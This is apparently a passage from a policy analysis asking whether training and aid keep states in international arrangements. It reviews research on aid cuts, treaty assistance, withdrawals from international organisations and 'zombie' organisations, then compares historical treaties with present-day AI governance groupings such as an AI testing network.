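If aid had been keeping these governments aligned with the United States, some of them should have moved away from it. The Guardian reported that countries were voting less often with the United States and more often with China, but this was mainly because the United States had changed its own positions. The political scientist Erik Voeten checked which countries had moved by looking at resolutions that come up for a vote year after year. His article *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (Good Authority, 2026) reports that 104 countries changed no vote on these resolutions in 2025 and most others changed one or two. The United States changed 12, its highest number in any year.

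This is weak evidence against the idea that aid was buying loyalty. Many of the 104 countries are rich and received no aid, and a government may repeat an old vote out of habit for years after its reasons have gone. No published study seems to have compared the votes or memberships of countries that lost a lot of aid with those of similar countries that lost little. Recipients also may not have had another donor to turn to. Devex's *Trump dumps and defunds over 60 international orgs* reported in January 2026 that China had not increased its aid in Asia, although many people had predicted it would.

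The best studies of the USAID cuts so far are about violence. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compares African regions that had depended heavily on USAID with regions that had not. Conflict rose by 12.3 percent in the most dependent regions, according to Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds*. *Aid shocks and political conflict* (Graham, 2026), which used a method registered in advance, also found a substantial increase. Neither study examines whether aid keeps states aligned with donors, but their method would suit that question well. Donors tend to favor friendly states, which usually makes the effect of aid on alignment hard to isolate, but Washington made these cuts suddenly and for its own reasons.

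### Treaties that promise help

*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, is the large study closest to the question. It examines which features of more than 200 environmental treaties go with more states joining. Treaties that promised assistance attracted substantially more members. Precise obligations deterred states, but monitoring and enforcement did not, which is a more hopeful result than Downs and colleagues' work would suggest.

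The finding is about joining treaties, so it doesn't show whether members stay or take part. It is also about promised assistance, which may differ from the assistance delivered. The biological weapons treaty, for example, has an assistance clause but almost no programme to carry it out. Negotiators probably also write assistance into treaties that poor countries are already interested in, which would make the promise look more effective than it is.

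Mohrenberg, Koubi and Bernauer argue that a treaty fund can lower participation as well as raise it. Members can draw on the fund but also have to pay into it, which makes joining more expensive for states that expect to pay.

### How rarely states leave

States withdraw from international organisations so rarely that a full membership list proves very little. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. About half of the states that left later came back. The Netherlands, for example, left the whaling commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977.

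Their earlier statistical analysis covered 493 organisations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. It put the rate at roughly 0.04 percent a year, or one withdrawal for every 2,500 years that a state spends as a member. The Network's ten members stayed for its first 20 months. At the average rate, there was less than a 1 percent chance that any of them would leave in that time. The ozone treaty has had very roughly 6,000 years of membership in total, which would normally produce two or three withdrawals, so even its perfect record is only mildly impressive. (The rate comes from formal organisations with secretariats, and treaties and informal networks may differ.)

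States were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members. Neither nationalism nor strict enforcement was a consistent cause. Departures don't usually spread, although they can when a powerful state leaves first.

The clearest example of one state's departure spreading to others is UNIDO, the UN agency that runs some of the ozone fund's projects. Britain left it in 2012, and Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia followed by 2017. UNIDO helps developing countries industrialise, and none of these nine is a developing country, so the states that left were donors, as the ten-state example would predict.

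The United States has gone further, announcing plans in January 2026 to leave 66 international bodies. One was the Colombo Plan Council, which began as a council for technical cooperation in South and Southeast Asia. The planned withdrawal is less drastic than the number suggests, because the country belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and only a handful of them are on the list. But several of the 66 bodies work on development, so the researchers expect gaps in funding and technical knowledge.

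An organisation can often survive the withdrawal of members. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals and collapse are generally linked, although the departure of founding members does raise the risk. The remaining states may even agree more easily, but they will still need someone to pay for the training.

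Neither study emphasises foreign assistance as a factor in withdrawal, so they don't show whether a state that receives training is less likely to leave than one that doesn't.

### Organisations that meet and achieve little

Because so few states resign, an arrangement is much more likely to decay with its membership intact. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) tried to measure such decay in 70 organisations that promote trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. Gray estimated how much the members would be expected to trade with one another, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least that much. It counted as a zombie if it met but trade fell short, and as dead if it was inactive.

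About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. Zombies and dead organisations were more common where staff had little independence and where the headquarters was in a city that is hard to recruit to. Gray measured how hard a city is to recruit to by the extra pay the US State Department gives diplomats for living there. The secretariat of the Caribbean trade bloc CARICOM, in Georgetown, Guyana, once attracted excellent people, but a report CARICOM commissioned in 2012 found that young staff stayed just long enough to improve their CVs.

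The measure is limited because trade depends on much besides the organisation. Hardship pay also reflects crime and poverty, which could hold back trade directly. And the West African bloc ECOWAS did little for trade but later built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping force. Still, the study is a warning for AI, where providers concentrate on training officials in member states. The quality of the people who run the shared body may matter as much.

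In a 2026 policy brief, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones, and distinguishes between life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. Under this scheme, the Network's pause in joint testing could be stagnation or change. Another year of records should help to determine which.

### Why these studies don't measure AI training

No study discussed here looks at what happens when one country trains another's officials to test AI models. The vote studies are about money, which a president can spend before an election. Training reaches a few technical staff, who may have no influence on foreign policy.

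The studies also measure the wrong outcomes for this question. A government can vote with the United States, stay in an organisation and trade heavily with its neighbours without ever sharing a test result or delaying a model's release. The environmental treaties are a closer comparison because they require governments to regulate private companies, but the study measures whether governments ratified the treaties, not whether they regulated the companies.

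Researchers also could not simply repeat these studies with AI data. To estimate what makes members leave, they would need cases of members leaving, and no member has left the Network. Even if some had, ten members would be too few, and the provider did not choose them at random. It would be more practical to measure things that vary from month to month, such as staff lent, tests run and incidents reported.

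### The cases side by side

Until somebody does that, the individual cases are the better guide. The table lists their main features and includes the biological weapons treaty as an example of an agreement that offers almost no help.

| Case | Type of help | Condition attached | Penalty for staying out | Who could end the help | Shock | Participation | Cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
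| Nuclear treaty | Small projects; trade in reactors and fuel | Agency membership for projects; inspections for trade | Harder to buy nuclear technology | Agency's Board; supplier states | Help stopped for North Korea and Iran | North Korea left, Iran stayed | Three failed reviews in a row |
| Biological weapons treaty | Almost none | None | None | Individual donors | Inspection talks collapsed in 2001 | Nobody has left | Deadlock over inspections and help |
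| Soviet weapons | Equipment, building work, grants | Openness, often waived | None | Either government | Russian recovery; Crimea | Russia left; Ukraine and Kazakhstan stayed | Good on projects, poor on access |
| Ozone treaty | Factory conversion, national offices, training | Membership; for China, verified cuts | Trade ban | Donors, every three years | Illegal CFC-11; smaller budget from 2027 | Nobody has left | High compliance, resistance to monitoring |
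| Budapest Convention | Legal drafting, police and court training | Fullest help for members and invited states | No access to the contact network | Donors, mainly the EU | Rival UN treaty; brief American pause | Grew from 41 to 82 | Few ratifications of the new protocol |
| Customs agreement | Separate projects from donors | None; duties wait for help | None specific to the agreement | Each donor | Falling aid | 162 of 166 WTO members | Real progress, overstated on paper |
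| AI Network | Shared methods, joint tests | Invitation | None | Leading institutes | New American government | All ten stayed | No known joint test since July 2025 |
| American AI access and Pax Silica | Model access, technology sales, small projects | Washington's approval | Possible loss of favour | US government | Export controls of June 2026 | Ten states joined Pax Silica | Members asked for reassurance |
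| WAICO and Chinese offers | Training places, open models | None for most offers | None | China, but not for downloaded models | None yet | 38 signatories | Too early to judge |
| UN and ASEAN programmes | Courses, advice | Nominating a centre; ASEAN membership | None | Host governments and donors | None yet | Wide | Too early to judge |

The table can't isolate the effect of any one feature because it has only ten rows and the cases differ in so many ways. The rows also aren't independent, since the United States is a major provider or supplier in most of them. They are still useful for ruling out possible explanations.

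States left only two of these arrangements, and both required access to something the departing state wanted to hide. North Korea was resisting inspectors, and Russia was tired of having foreigners at its weapons sites. No state left an arrangement that required little, whether it came with generous help or none. The ozone treaty is the exception worth studying, because it required real changes and still kept every member.

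Monitoring caused trouble in nearly all the older cases, from Russia's warhead sites to the ozone treaty's air measurements and even the customs database, where nobody's security was at stake. AI providers should therefore expect partner states to welcome training in testing models much more readily than a duty to share the results.

The cases differ most in which side ended or reduced the assistance. Russia ended the assistance it received because it no longer needed the money. In the customs agreement and the ozone fund, donors are reducing assistance that recipients still want. Training that makes partners self-sufficient helps when budgets fall, but not when a partner has come to prefer privacy.

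### They already wanted to join

The simplest rival explanation is that assistance follows cooperation without causing it. If so, states should join before they receive assistance, and states that receive none should join at similar rates.

Much of the table is consistent with states joining because they were already interested. The biological weapons treaty reached nearly full membership with almost no assistance, most polluters joined the ozone treaty before it had a fund, and Canada and France needed no help to join the AI Network. Prior interest is enough to explain membership in AI arrangements that don't require states to do anything difficult.

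Prior interest explains compliance less well. The governments that failed to file ozone reports were already members, and reporting became almost universal after the fund paid for staff. Prior interest also can't explain a government that refuses to join, states its conditions and joins once they are met.

### Staying out was costly

Penalties best explain some of the hardest cases, such as South Korea's decision to join the ozone treaty and the restraint of governments that relied on foreign reactors and fuel.

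But most of the arrangements in the table impose little or no penalty, and states still joined them, so penalties can't be necessary for participation in general. They seem to matter when membership requires a state to give something up, as in the ten-state example. The studies of environmental treaties and of withdrawals suggest that penalties don't drive states away either.

Penalties are also hard to separate from help, as in the nuclear fuel contracts. The American export controls of June 2026 don't resolve this difficulty, because no partner could have avoided them by behaving well.

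### They shared a security interest

On this view, governments cooperate with their friends, and friendship leads to both the training and the membership. Trade provides good evidence for this, even though one might expect commercial motives to dominate there. Davis and Wilf (2017), in *Joining the Club*, found that political ties did more than gains from trade to determine which states joined the WTO and its predecessor. Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, report that members of economic organisations welcome or exclude applicants according to how similar the applicants' foreign policies are to their own. Members can do this most easily where they have discretion over whom to admit.

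Most members of the AI Network are close partners of the United States, and most early members of Pax Silica were also on good terms with it. Shared interests are therefore a better explanation than training for who was invited to these groups.

They explain other cases less well. Kenya and Kazakhstan have joined groups on both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons while they were enemies. Russia left the science centre while relations were good, but went on accepting help with nuclear security for months after it annexed Crimea. A narrow shared interest, such as keeping plutonium away from thieves, can apparently keep two hostile governments cooperating for years, as long as each still needs the other's help.

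### India and China in 1990

India and China's shift on the ozone treaty is hard to attribute to any of the three. Both had stayed out of the treaty, could withstand its trade ban and were not allies of the main donors. They changed their position when the London meeting offered money and technology.

Even here, the help worked partly because the recipients' future refrigerators could have undone everyone else's cuts, which gave donors good reason to meet their terms. Few of the governments now receiving AI training could damage an AI agreement that much by staying out, and providers know this when they decide how much to offer.
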